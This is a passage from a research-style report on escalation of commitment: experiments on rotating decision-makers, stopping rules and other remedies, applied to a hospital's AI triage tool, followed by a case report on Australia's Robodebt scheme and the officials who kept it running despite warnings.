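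Differences in how responsible the students felt did not explain this gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who set a goal are more motivated to reach it. If so, a new overseer could help even when nobody is trying to justify an earlier choice. The students who inherited the goal had also put in no effort, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. This matters less for a hospital, because a real successor usually lacks both the predecessor's goal and the predecessor's months of work.

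People who are less attached to an earlier choice do not necessarily judge it better. Most of the inheritors in the first experiment split their time almost evenly, as people might if they had no strong view. For students who had already circled some a's, staying with the original goal could be sensible, because that progress still counted towards it.

### When successors judged the odds better

Dunegan and colleagues used a problem with a clearer right answer. They asked 123 employees with managerial experience to imagine running a division of their own firm, an international engineering company. The division had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000. The average recovery would be $20,000, so continuing would lose $20,000 on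 average.

Half the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Participants were also told that this earlier decision showed either good or poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| | Earlier decision described as good judgement | Earlier decision described as poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made it | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
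| Predecessor made it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Replacing the decision-maker made little difference overall. Thirty of 60 original decision-makers continued, as did 26 of 58 successors. But the original decision-makers were much more likely to continue after praise than after criticism, while successors showed no significant difference between the two.

Dunegan and colleagues concluded that an organisation might do better to keep the original manager and describe disappointing results in negative terms. Another of their measures favours replacing the manager. They asked what chance of success would be just high enough to justify spending the $40,000. The correct answer is 40%. Successors averaged 40% or 41%, whether the verdict was praise or criticism. Original decision-makers averaged 29% after praise, which made them too eager to spend, and 49% after criticism, which would lead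 them to turn down some good bets.

The successors' accuracy may be partly luck, because individual answers varied widely and the averages leave out 18 people who gave no figure. The options were also worded as gains after praise and as losses after criticism, so the wording may have caused part of the difference. A hospital that followed the advice and criticised its officers for every poor result would probably get less candid reports from them. Keil and colleagues' survey of software auditors found that concealing bad news was a good predictor of escalation.

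### Successors who take the predecessor's side

*Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) argues that replacing a decision-maker fails to stop escalation when the new one feels connected to the old one. Its example is Lyndon Johnson, who had been John F. Kennedy's vice-president and inherited from him a commitment of 16,000 troops in Vietnam in 1963. By the end of Johnson's presidency there were 537,000. The war had many causes, so the example proves little by itself, but the paper also reports three experiments.

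In the first study, 55 students read Staw's story about the two company divisions. An earlier participant, "BG", had put money into the consumer division, which then did worse than the other. Some students imagined what BG had thought and felt while deciding, and the others tried to stay objective. All then took over as vice-president and divided another $10 million between the divisions. Those who had taken BG's perspective gave the failing consumer division 0.58 standard deviations more than the others did.

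That comparison leaves open whether sympathy raised investment or the instruction to be objective lowered it. In the second experiment, 54 students therefore wrote about a day in the life of "NS", some with instructions to see the day through his eyes and the rest with no special instructions. They then learned that NS had hired a manager who ran over budget and lost an important contract. Students who had taken NS's perspective offered this manager a combination of pay rise and extra holiday that was 0.59 standard deviations better than what the other students offered.

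The third experiment used 33 economics students, who might be expected to avoid this error. Some wrote about working with other people and some about working alone. All then faced the two-division problem, knowing nothing about the person who had made the first choice. Those who had written about working with others still invested 0.96 standard deviations more in the failing division than those who had written about working alone. They also felt less good about themselves after seeing its results, which Gunia and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were justifying someone else's decision as if it were their own. On average, though, they rated their feelings at exactly the neutral midpoint of the scale, so they were hardly distressed.

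Samples this small can't measure an effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about 0.04 to 1.1 standard deviations, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Even if the true effects were as big as the reported ones, three experiments of these sizes would all reach statistical significance only about one time in four. That makes it more likely that luck or unreported attempts contributed to the results. *Vicarious entrapment*, the published article by Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, reports four experiments, but a large preregistered replication would be more convincing than another small experiment.

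The three experiments also had no comparison group of people who had made the first choice themselves. Their results suggest that a sympathetic successor invests more than a detached one, but do not show whether that successor is as committed as the original overseer. A hospital might still gain by replacing an enthusiastic officer with that officer's deputy, though less than it hoped.

Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders, but *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. Across eight experiments with 6,076 people, participants changed their choices because of what somebody else had invested, regardless of how close they felt to that person. In the cake scenario described earlier, the buyer could be a friend, a work acquaintance or a stranger, and the Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments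 Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* reports that this had no obvious effect on whether people kept eating.

The two sets of results may not conflict. Imagining someone's thoughts while they made a decision is different from reading that the person is a friend, and the imagining may be what matters. Where the results do disagree, Olivola's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from more than forty times as many people. However, the experiments relied on imagined scenarios, and *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* points out that nobody had yet tested the interpersonal effect on actual behaviour.

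For the triage tool, the lesson is mostly about the handover. A newcomer who spends a week hearing the outgoing officer explain why she chose this vendor is learning to see the decision from her perspective, and may take on her commitment to it. Even a newcomer who has never met her may be influenced by the first page of the proposal, which lists the $8 million the hospital has already spent.

### Banks under new management

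*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and write off a loan when they give up on collecting it. The banks did more of both after senior executives left. Neither predicted later departures, which makes it less likely that the banks first admitted their losses and then dismissed the people responsible.

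A link between new bank executives and loan write-offs does not show that fresh judgement caused the write-offs, because a bank may hire new executives to clean up its loans. New executives also have a selfish reason to admit losses quickly, because people will blame their predecessors and later results will look better by comparison. The same incentive could lead a new chief AI officer to declare an inherited program a failure in the first month, whatever its prospects.

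A better test would use executives who left for reasons unrelated to their loans. Government-controlled banks in India provide one, because their chief executives must retire at a fixed age. *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) reports that 11 of these 27 banks changed chief executive during the global financial crisis because of this rule. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar et al., 2018) found that new chief executives who took over after a mandatory retirement set aside more money for future bad loans and reduced lending.

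This is weaker evidence for bringing in someone new than it first appears. The researchers considered whether the newcomers were ending "ever-greening", in which a bank lends more to a failing borrower so that the old loan appears healthy, but concluded that this could not explain the results. They propose that a new chief executive knows less about what the bank has on its books and becomes cautious as a result. Share prices fell after the changes, so investors did not regard them as good news. It is hard to tell from outside whether a newcomer is cutting back because they understand the program better than their predecessor did or because they understand it less.

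### A fresh mind or an instruction to change course

Chulkov and Barron tested their account of reputation on more than 3,000 US firms, using data from 1992 to 2018. They looked at whether a firm began to report discontinued operations, which are parts of the business that it is closing or selling. Firms did so after chief executives left unexpectedly, and their profitability also fell relative to their industry. The study found no significant link when the chief executive left through a planned succession or because of illness.

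The circumstances of the departure seem to matter as well as the newcomer's lack of stake in the old decisions. If having no stake were enough, any successor should have been able to help, including someone who takes over from a sick chief executive and did not choose the failing projects. Chulkov and Barron's explanation is that executives who leave unexpectedly have often been hiding failures, which their successors then uncover. A board that has just forced someone out may also tell the replacement to change direction.

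The comparison is not decisive. Few chief executives leave because of illness, so it could easily miss a real effect. In a planned succession, the outgoing chief executive may have trained the new one for years, which is the kind of connection Gunia and colleagues warn about. Guenzel's acquisition data suggest that personal history matters, since accidental costs had a stronger effect while the executive who made the purchase was still in office.

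Public AI programs also leave the effect of replacing the decision-maker unclear. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, continued under a series of ministers, while a new mayor in New York moved to end the city's faulty chatbot. A mayor from outside the previous administration has no reason to protect its projects and may have campaigned on saving money.

Researchers could separate the two influences by giving successors different instructions when they take over a disappointing program. They would order some to cut costs, order others to complete the rollout, and ask the rest only to decide what is best from now on. Original overseers would receive the same three instructions. If the instructions affected both groups equally, and successors decided no differently from original overseers, a hospital could get the benefit of rotation by changing the instructions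 it gives its current officer.

### How the prospect of replacement changes reports

A rotation rule also affects how people behave before anyone is replaced. In *Banking on Commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that had introduced safeguards against overcommitment to troubled borrowers. As a side effect, the safeguards made staff reluctant to classify borrowers as troubled. If an AI officer loses control of a program as soon as she reports that it is failing, she has a similar reason to describe the failure as mixed results.

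Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank that routinely moved its loan officers between borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Reporting a problem oneself damages a career less than having a successor discover it.

The difference between the banks is probably due to what triggers the change. When a bad report triggers safeguards that affect its author, staff can avoid them by reporting less. Staff can't avoid a handover on a fixed date this way, and bad news will come out anyway. This is an inference from two banks that also differed in other ways, but it supports setting the handover date in an AI program's plan from the start.

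In Chulkov and Barron's model, executives who expect to leave the firm have more reason to hide a failure because they will escape the consequences. The loan officers' honesty also seems to contradict this model, but a loan officer who changes borrowers still works for the same bank. A hospital that rotates its overseers should therefore keep the outgoing overseer on staff where it can, and record which results she reported before the handover.

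### The costs of a newcomer

A new chief AI officer may see that the error rate doubled in March but not know, as her predecessor did, that the cause was one ward entering arrival times in the wrong field. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* treats this loss of knowledge as a central problem because a bank's operations are opaque and its risks can change dramatically in a short time. The problem can be worse in AI programs, since a vendor may update the model several times a year and much of what staff learn about its faults is never written down.

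Newcomers may also stop too soon, and most tests of rotation would not reveal this. *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, a description of a project that began in 2012, published by the German research funder Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, points out that stopping was the right choice in all previous tests of such remedies, so a remedy that only made people more afraid of risk would have passed. The project's leader, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, warned that these remedies might lead people to end projects that would have recovered from early setbacks.

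Doerflinger and colleagues' card game showed signs of this, as newcomers gave up good hands too early. The evidence from *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* is weaker, because the right split of the money is unclear, but successors in that study were less supportive of inherited successes as well as inherited failures. On average, they gave only $9.0 million out of $20 million to a division that had returned to profit, although the other division was still declining.

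Whether this cost outweighs the benefit depends on how bad the failing programs are. Suppose a hospital group has 20 disappointing AI programs, each with an expansion on the same terms as the triage tool's. Eight have a 35% chance of success, so expanding each one gains $0.85 million on average. The other 12 have a 25% chance, so expanding each one loses $0.25 million on average. A committed overseer who expands all 20 can expect to gain $3.8 million. A sceptical successor who refuses ten of the 12 poor expansions, but also four of the eight good ones, can expect to gain $2.9 million.

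If the poor programs had a 15% chance of success, each of those expansions would lose $1.35 million. The committed overseer would lose $9.4 million, while the successor would gain $0.7 million. Rotation is therefore most useful where a hospital could lose a lot by expanding a bad program. When an AI tool harms patients, the harm goes well beyond the money counted in this example.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiments suggest that replacing the decision-maker doesn't prevent escalation when the successor already likes the program. Organisations tend to choose such successors unintentionally. A hospital that advertises for someone to "lead our AI transformation" will attract people who want to expand AI, and the outgoing officer may recommend a deputy who shares her opinion of the tool.

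### Choosing the successor

The evidence favours a successor who had no part in the purchase and no strong preference for this tool over its rivals. The lack of a strong preference is easy to overlook and may matter more. Hospitals could check for it by asking members of the selection panel to rate the competing tools privately before the purchase. They could later give the expansion decision to someone whose ratings were close together. Choosing the tool's strongest critic would introduce a bias against it.

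It probably also helps if the replacement is not close to the predecessor, although the evidence comes from small experiments, and Olivola's results suggest that sunk costs influence people even when a stranger incurred them. Someone who oversees another AI program in the same hospital might be a good choice. She would know how such tools fail and could read the error reports with little introduction, but she should not be the outgoing officer's deputy or expect the officer to judge her own program in return.

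The newcomer still needs what the predecessor knows. One way to learn this without absorbing too much of her enthusiasm is to request a written list of known faults, recent fixes and unresolved complaints, and then let the newcomer ask her questions. The predecessor would have no vote. This arrangement is untested, but it would keep the information about the faulty ward records and avoid the week of persuasion.

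The hospital should also leave the successor free to expand, hold or stop the program, and say so when it makes the appointment. A person hired to make cuts will probably make them, so the cuts would be weak evidence about whether the tool was worth keeping. In a small hospital where only one person understands the system, transferring the whole program to someone else could do more harm than good. Such a hospital could leave her in charge of daily operation and ask an overseer from a neighbouring hospital to decide on the $3 million.

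## Stop criteria, accountability and other tested remedies

A hospital that can't replace the officer in charge of its triage tool can still change how she decides. It could set a target for the tool in advance, ask her to explain her reasoning, or make it safer for her to admit a failure. Researchers have tested such remedies on students and executives making imaginary business decisions, and in one case on people playing cards for money. None of the experiments involved AI programs, and most can't show whether a remedy improves judgement or only makes people quit more often.

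### Six remedies side by side

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways to reduce people's further spending after a bad result. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe the 1992 paper as the first to develop and compare such methods, and report that three of the six worked.

| Remedy | What it involved | Further spending after bad results |
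|---|---|---|
| Minimum targets | Participants wrote down target levels that would lead to a change of policy if missed | Lower |
| Less threatening failure | Participants had less reason to worry about justifying themselves | Lower |
| Accountability for the process | Participants expected others to judge how they made the decision | Lower |
| Accountability for the outcome | Participants expected others to judge how well their first investment turned out | Higher |
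| Thorough analysis | Participants listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction |
| Decisions as a sign of ability | Participants read that their decisions were reliable signs of their abilities | No reduction |

The difference between the two kinds of accountability fits the self-justification explanation. An officer whose superiors judge her by the triage tool's results needs the tool to succeed. If they judge her by how carefully she weighed the evidence, she can cancel the tool and still defend herself. Listing advantages and disadvantages may have failed because a committed person can easily think of more advantages.

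But the results on accountability have not held up. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found neither effect. A second experiment, with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, also found neither. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of Simonson and Staw's paper and records it as failed. The replication did not cover minimum targets or less threatening failure, so those two results have not been retested.

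A hospital should not expect to reduce escalation by requiring an officer to record how she reached her decision. The record would still help whoever reviews the program next, so the hospital may have reason to require it.

### Reassurance can backfire

Before Simonson and Staw's experiment, Staw and Jerry Ross had recommended making failure less threatening. They advised organisations to tell a generally competent manager that a failed decision had been a good one at the time. The engineering-firm experiment by Dunegan and colleagues is evidence against this advice, since the original decision-makers were much more likely to continue after praise than after criticism.

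*The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalation of commitment* (Sivanathan, Molden and colleagues, 2008) suggests why reassurance might fail. In the first study, 80 students faced Staw's choice between two company divisions and learned that the one they had picked had done badly. Among students who filled in a self-esteem questionnaire before dividing another $20 million, those with high self-esteem reinvested less in that division. Self-esteem wasn't randomly assigned, so these students may have differed in other ways too. The second study addressed this problem by giving people a chance to affirm a value that mattered to them, which also reduced escalation.

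In the third study, people escalated less after affirming a trait with little bearing on the investment, such as creativity, but more after affirming their ability to make decisions, perhaps because this reminded them of the standard they had just failed to meet. Dunegan and colleagues praised their participants' judgement, which is the kind of reassurance that increased escalation here.

A hospital director who praises the chief AI officer's judgment of software could make it harder for her to give up an AI tool. Praise for something unrelated, such as her teaching, might make it easier, but she may well guess the reason if it comes just before a vote on the tool.

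### Who sets the stopping rule

Minimum targets have some support besides Simonson and Staw's result. Pala and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Kernan and Lord in which setting explicit goals reduced further investment. The evidence is less favourable when managers set the rules for themselves.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran experiments in which senior executives had to decide what to do about a new product that was failing. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing. Boulding and colleagues then tested five remedies:

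- drawing attention to uncertainty and possible bad outcomes
- drawing attention to the opportunity cost of continuing
- committing at launch to a stopping rule that somebody else had set
- committing at launch to a stopping rule of the executive's own
- giving the later decision to a different person, which is rotation.

Neither better information nor a stopping rule that executives had written themselves did much to reduce the bias. According to Pala and colleagues, the most effective remedies were rotation and a stopping rule set by someone else. Both leave less to the judgement of the person who launched the product, who might otherwise interpret new information in its favour.

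An officer who writes her own rule can choose an easy target, then ignore or revise it when the results come in. If the hospital board had set the target, she would have to ignore or revise it more openly. The executives also wrote their rules at launch, when people tend to be hopeful. This may explain why self-set rules helped them so little, although minimum targets had worked for Simonson and Staw's participants. The two experiments differed in too many ways to be sure.

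Boulding and colleagues also found that managers who believed they could control the uncertainties still tended to escalate. This could be a particular problem with AI programs because overseers often have some control. An officer can adjust the score at which the triage tool marks a patient as urgent, or ask the vendor for a new version, and so nearly always has one more thing to try before admitting the target is out of reach.

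The finding that better information does little for executives may not apply to everyone. Pala and colleagues asked students to imagine sitting on the board of a supermarket chain and backing a strategy of discount prices. After learning that the strategy was doing badly, some students received a list of factors for the company to monitor, others received a causal loop diagram showing how such factors affect one another, and a comparison group received neither. All the students could then invest up to €1 million more.

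On average, students with the diagram invested €433,000, those with the list €489,000 and those with neither €624,000. Only the difference between the diagram and no help was clearly significant, and the diagram did not significantly outperform the list. The analysis covered 116 of the 168 students who took part, so the groups were fairly small. The students had also held their opinions for only twenty minutes, so a diagram may have influenced them more than it would influence executives.

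### Quitting too often

All these experiments count less spending as success. A remedy could therefore pass simply by making people more averse to risk, an objection Schulz-Hardt raises in the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft project description. Such a remedy might also lead people to underfund good projects, so a fair test must include some projects that deserve to continue.

Suppose an officer would approve nine out of ten good expansions of AI programs and eight out of ten poor ones. With one remedy, she approves only five of the poor ones and still approves nine of the good ones. With another, she also approves five of the poor ones, but only six of the good ones. The two remedies would look equally effective in an experiment that used only failing programs.

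If each good expansion gains $0.85 million on average and each poor one loses $0.25 million, as in the rotation example, refusing three poor expansions saves $0.75 million. The second remedy also refuses three good ones, which forgoes $2.55 million, so it would leave the hospital $1.8 million worse off than no remedy.

Budgets set in advance can also make people stop too early. The German project description cites 1995 research by Chip Heath as evidence that people sometimes reduce their commitment too far. Heath found that people who have set a budget tend to stop when their spending reaches it, even if the next investment would be worthwhile. Under the $10 million budget imagined earlier, the hospital would refuse the triage expansion whether its chance of success was 25% or 90%. With a $12 million budget, it could fund the expansion in both cases. Because the limit counts money already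 spent, it can produce the sunk cost error in reverse. A budget is still a sensible way to limit losses when nobody can estimate the chance of success, or when the hospital has no more money.

A stop criterion can also end a good program by chance. Suppose the hospital will halt the tool if it misses more than 2% of urgent cases in a quarter, and 400 urgent patients arrive each quarter. A tool that misses 3% in the long run would breach the limit in about 85% of quarters. But a tool that misses only 1.5%, which meets the standard, would still breach the limit in about 15% of quarters, and its chance of at least one breach in a year is nearly half. The hospital could reduce this risk by counting cases over a longer period, or by having a breach trigger a review instead of ending the program permanently.

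People can also easily credit a remedy with a change that would have happened anyway. In *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018) gave 110 students the story of the radar-evading plane and up to four requests for more money, each with further bad news. They estimated that 98% continued at the first request but only 68% at the fourth. Students became less confident as they went on, and those with less confidence were more likely to quit at the next request. If a hospital introduces a stopping rule and its officers drop more programs the following year, they may be responding to another year of bad reports rather than to the rule.

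### Planning to think again

An if-then plan links a situation to a response, so that the person remembers to respond when the situation arises. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) tested plans in which the response was to think carefully.

In Doerflinger and colleagues' first experiment, 83 people worked through a German version of Staw's problem. Some of them wrote out three times, "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" They later invested about 0.37 standard deviations less in the division they had chosen, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The plan seemed to lower investment after both good and bad results, which the researchers acknowledge. The same pattern would appear if the plan only made people more cautious, but the experiment was too small to show whether that was how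 it worked.

They then used a version of the card game described earlier, in which only some hands were worth playing. Players could see the computer's cards as well as their own.

In the last experiment, each of 102 people planned to deliberate whenever a new card appeared, planned to decide quickly, or made no plan. The published estimates imply that with a 90% chance of losing, people who planned to deliberate paid for another card about 65% of the time, compared with 74% for people without a plan. With a 20% chance of losing, the figures were 95% and 96%. Planning to deliberate therefore seems to have discouraged people from continuing when they were likely to lose, with little effect when they were unlikely to lose.

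A good remedy should produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The advantage was statistically significant only over people who planned to decide quickly, and just barely (p = 0.048). The advantage over having no plan was smaller and less certain.

The game also shows why "quit when you will probably lose" is a poor rule. Before the last card, a player had 160 points left and could stake them all for a chance of 620. Ignoring ties, staking them was worthwhile whenever the chance of winning was above 26%, so a player who quit every hand they would probably lose would have ended up with fewer points on average. The break-even point happens to be close to the 27% for the triage expansion.

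The action people plan to take also matters. Doerflinger and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen in which people answered quiz questions using a strategy they had chosen. Some planned to switch strategies if feedback was disappointing, and did so even when their recent results had been improving. Others planned to think about how the strategy had been going, and switched only if their recent results had also been getting worse. Similarly, a hospital that plans to review its AI tool after a bad audit could notice that errors had been falling since a software fix, while one that plans to drop the tool would not need to check for such a trend.

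If-then plans may work for committees too. In a 2015 experiment that Doerflinger and colleagues also describe, groups played city councillors who were funding a new kindergarten. Groups that planned to judge the project as neutral observers, with no responsibility for earlier decisions, escalated less. Such a plan requires almost no resources, because members only imagine the detachment that rotation is meant to provide. But the kindergarten was fictional, and people probably find it harder to imagine having no responsibility for a system they have defended in public.

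### Describing continuation as the active choice

Organisations sometimes require a vote to keep a program going, in the hope that people will think harder if they have to act. Experiments suggest that presenting continuation as an action can increase escalation. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, told participants that a rival had launched a better version of their radar-evading device. Some participants read that the project would end unless they acted to authorise more money, and others that it would continue unless they acted to stop it. In two of the four experiments, a third group read a neutral version. The table shows participants' average willingness to continue, on a scale from 0 to 100.

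| Experiment | Continuing is the action | Neutral wording | Stopping is the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57 | – | 40 |
| 166 Americans online | 54 | – | 45 |
| 299 Americans online | 50 | 42 | 39 |
| 229 participants, after time to reflect | 54 | 47 | 44 |

Across the four experiments, people were 0.37 standard deviations more willing to continue when continuing was described as the action. Feldman and Wong think bad news makes people want to act, whatever the action is. Describing stopping as the action did not significantly reduce escalation compared with neutral wording, so the main practical lesson is to avoid asking a board to "take action" to save a program.

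The two versions differed in funding as well as wording. The company had already approved the whole budget when stopping was the action, but had to make a new allocation when continuing was the action. All four experiments also used a project that was losing to a better rival, so they can't show how the wording affects decisions about good projects.

The results are at most a weak argument against giving programs an end date. Feldman and Wong made every participant choose, but in a real organisation a disappointing program may continue because nobody puts it on the agenda. An end date would stop a program everybody had forgotten. If the board does meet, the chair could ask whether to expand, hold or stop the program without presenting any option as the bold one.

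### Focusing on gains

Another approach tries to change what people are hoping for. In two studies of imaginary financial decisions, Molden and Hui (2011) found that people put less money into poorly performing investments after being prompted to think about growth and advancement. Someone who thinks about what the money could achieve next may be less concerned with erasing an old loss.

Other research makes this remedy look risky. Barsky and Zyphur (2016), in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, argue that people who focus on gains escalate for different reasons than people who want to avoid losses. In the experiments by Nickel and colleagues described earlier, managers with a strong focus on ideals and gains escalated more if they had once abandoned a project too soon. An officer who is excited about what AI could do for the hospital might therefore need no encouragement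 to think about growth. The prompt may better suit an officer who is trying to recover $8 million than one who is eager for the next version.

### Ranking the remedies

A stopping rule that someone else sets before launch is the best-supported remedy that leaves the same person in charge. It worked with senior executives, who resemble overseers more than students do, and a hospital can enforce it. Researchers still need to test it on projects that deserve to continue. If-then plans have been tested on such projects, but their effects were modest, and a hospital can require officers to write a plan but can't ensure that they think it through.

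The table ranks the remedies from strongest to weakest evidence. The order is a judgement, since few of the experiments compared remedies directly.

| Remedy | Evidence | Could an organisation impose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule set in advance by others | Among the most effective of five remedies tested on senior executives | Yes, if the overseer cannot change the rule alone |
| If-then plan to deliberate | Three fairly small experiments by one team, two of which included hands worth playing | Partly |
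| Avoiding "take action to continue" | Four experiments by two researchers, but it prevents an increase and adds no reduction | Yes |
| Affirming unrelated strengths | Experiments by one team, with a risk of backfiring | Hardly |
| List of factors or causal diagram | One student experiment, while better information did little for executives | Yes |
| Stopping rule set by the overseer | Minimum targets worked in one experiment, but executives' own rules did little | Yes, but the overseer may choose an easy target |
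| Budget set in advance | Limits spending, but can end good projects | Yes |
| Making failure less threatening | Worked in one experiment and seemed to backfire in another | Partly |
| Focus on gains | Two studies in favour, with other research pointing the other way | Hardly |
| Accountability for the process | One positive result, then two failed attempts to repeat it | Yes |

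## Case reports of programs that were continued and one that was stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme and New York City's MyCity chatbot stayed in use long after people had reported serious faults. Zillow, an American property company, closed its home-buying business about two weeks after the first public sign of trouble. Only the chatbot was AI in the current sense. Robodebt applied a fixed rule without machine learning, and Zillow used software to forecast house prices. But the overseers of all three had real money and public promises at stake and years of history with their programs, which experiments can only imitate.

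### Robodebt begins

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

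Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits. The averaging rule would assign her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, she would get a demand for money she didn't owe.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the idea came from a branch of the Department of Human Services that was under pressure to pursue more overpayments. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation.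 That year, Human Services also compared debts calculated by averaging with the amounts staff had worked out by hand, and found that just over 95% differed.

In January 2015, a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan. Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from its brief for Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The brief still said the plan needed new legislation. But the proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March said there would be no change to how officials assessed income, and the committee approved it.

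The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. It also found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Officials wanted the savings and pushed through a bad plan. These decisions were not escalation, because the scheme was not yet running. But because of the concealment, ministers who later took over the scheme could point to a Cabinet approval and assume that somebody had checked the law.

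Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people in May and June 2015. About 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a manager held it back. The Royal Commission thought this may have been because Campbell had heard the results in conversation and preferred not to have them in writing, or because her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

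The scheme started on 1 July 2015 with staff doing much of the work, and an online system followed a year later. In December 2016, as public complaints mounted, the government approved further measures against welfare overpayments. It was relying on these measures for a significant part of its plan to balance the budget.

### Warnings and responses

According to the Royal Commission, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the start of 2017, and the government should then have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically. Continuing the scheme after that fits the strict definition of escalation, because a fresh assessment would not have supported a program that raised inaccurate and probably unlawful debts.

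Alan Tudge, the human services minister, ordered improvements. The department suspended averaging for some cases, renamed the program and added a manual step before staff could use averaged income to calculate a debt, but it did not abandon averaging. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to keep it, although the Royal Commission pointed out that he could have raised the problem with a more senior minister. By July 2017, he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

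The department defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics described the other 20% as errors. Some of the 80% could also have been errors, because the department could calculate a debt by averaging when a person did not supply payslips. Counting every debt as correct assumed that averaging worked, which was the point in dispute, so the statistic could hardly have exposed the scheme's main fault.

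The table shows how officials responded to later warnings, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | Campbell told officials to stop preparing it |
| February–March 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice | Officials withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation |
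| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, but continued averaging |
| By June 2017 | The consultancy PwC had nearly finished a critical report | Campbell decided that PwC should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful | Officials neither had it finalised nor told the minister |
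| February 2019 | The Ombudsman sent Human Services a draft report with a section on the scheme's legality | Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, persuaded him in March to remove the section |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects | The department took five months to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion |

The Ombudsman's first investigation unintentionally helped the scheme. Because the departments had misled his office, he gave substantial weight in his April 2017 report to an assurance that the scheme was lawful. Officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. An outside review can make a failing program easier to defend if the reviewers depend on the program's staff for the facts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct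 by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

Court cases made the legal question unavoidable. Madeleine Masterton filed the first on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. It tried to avoid a ruling on averaging both in her case and in a second one, brought by Deanna Amato. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, but Leon did not give it to the minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October. On 19 November, Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, AAP reports, and the government closed it on 30 June 2020.

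The government had budgeted for savings of 4.772 billion Australian dollars over eight financial years. The forecast proved unreliable, as the Royal Commission put the actual savings at $406 million, less than a tenth of that amount. It put the costs at $971 million, for a net cost of $565 million. The costs include suspending and winding back the scheme, so these figures do not show what a minister in 2017 would have expected to gain or lose by continuing it.

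### Savings, saving face and fear

The savings target explains the beginning of Robodebt better than self-justification does. In 2014 the scheme had not yet started, so there were no earlier results to explain away. The Royal Commission concluded that once the scheme was running, the focus on savings and promised results meant "it was never an option to stop".

A savings target differs from a sunk cost because it concerns money the government still hopes to receive. Stopping Robodebt would have left a gap in the budget, which a new minister would have inherited along with the scheme. But it was becoming clear that the scheme would never reach its target, so much of the gap already existed and stopping would only have revealed it. A minister could easily mistake the embarrassment of revealing the gap for a loss caused by stopping.

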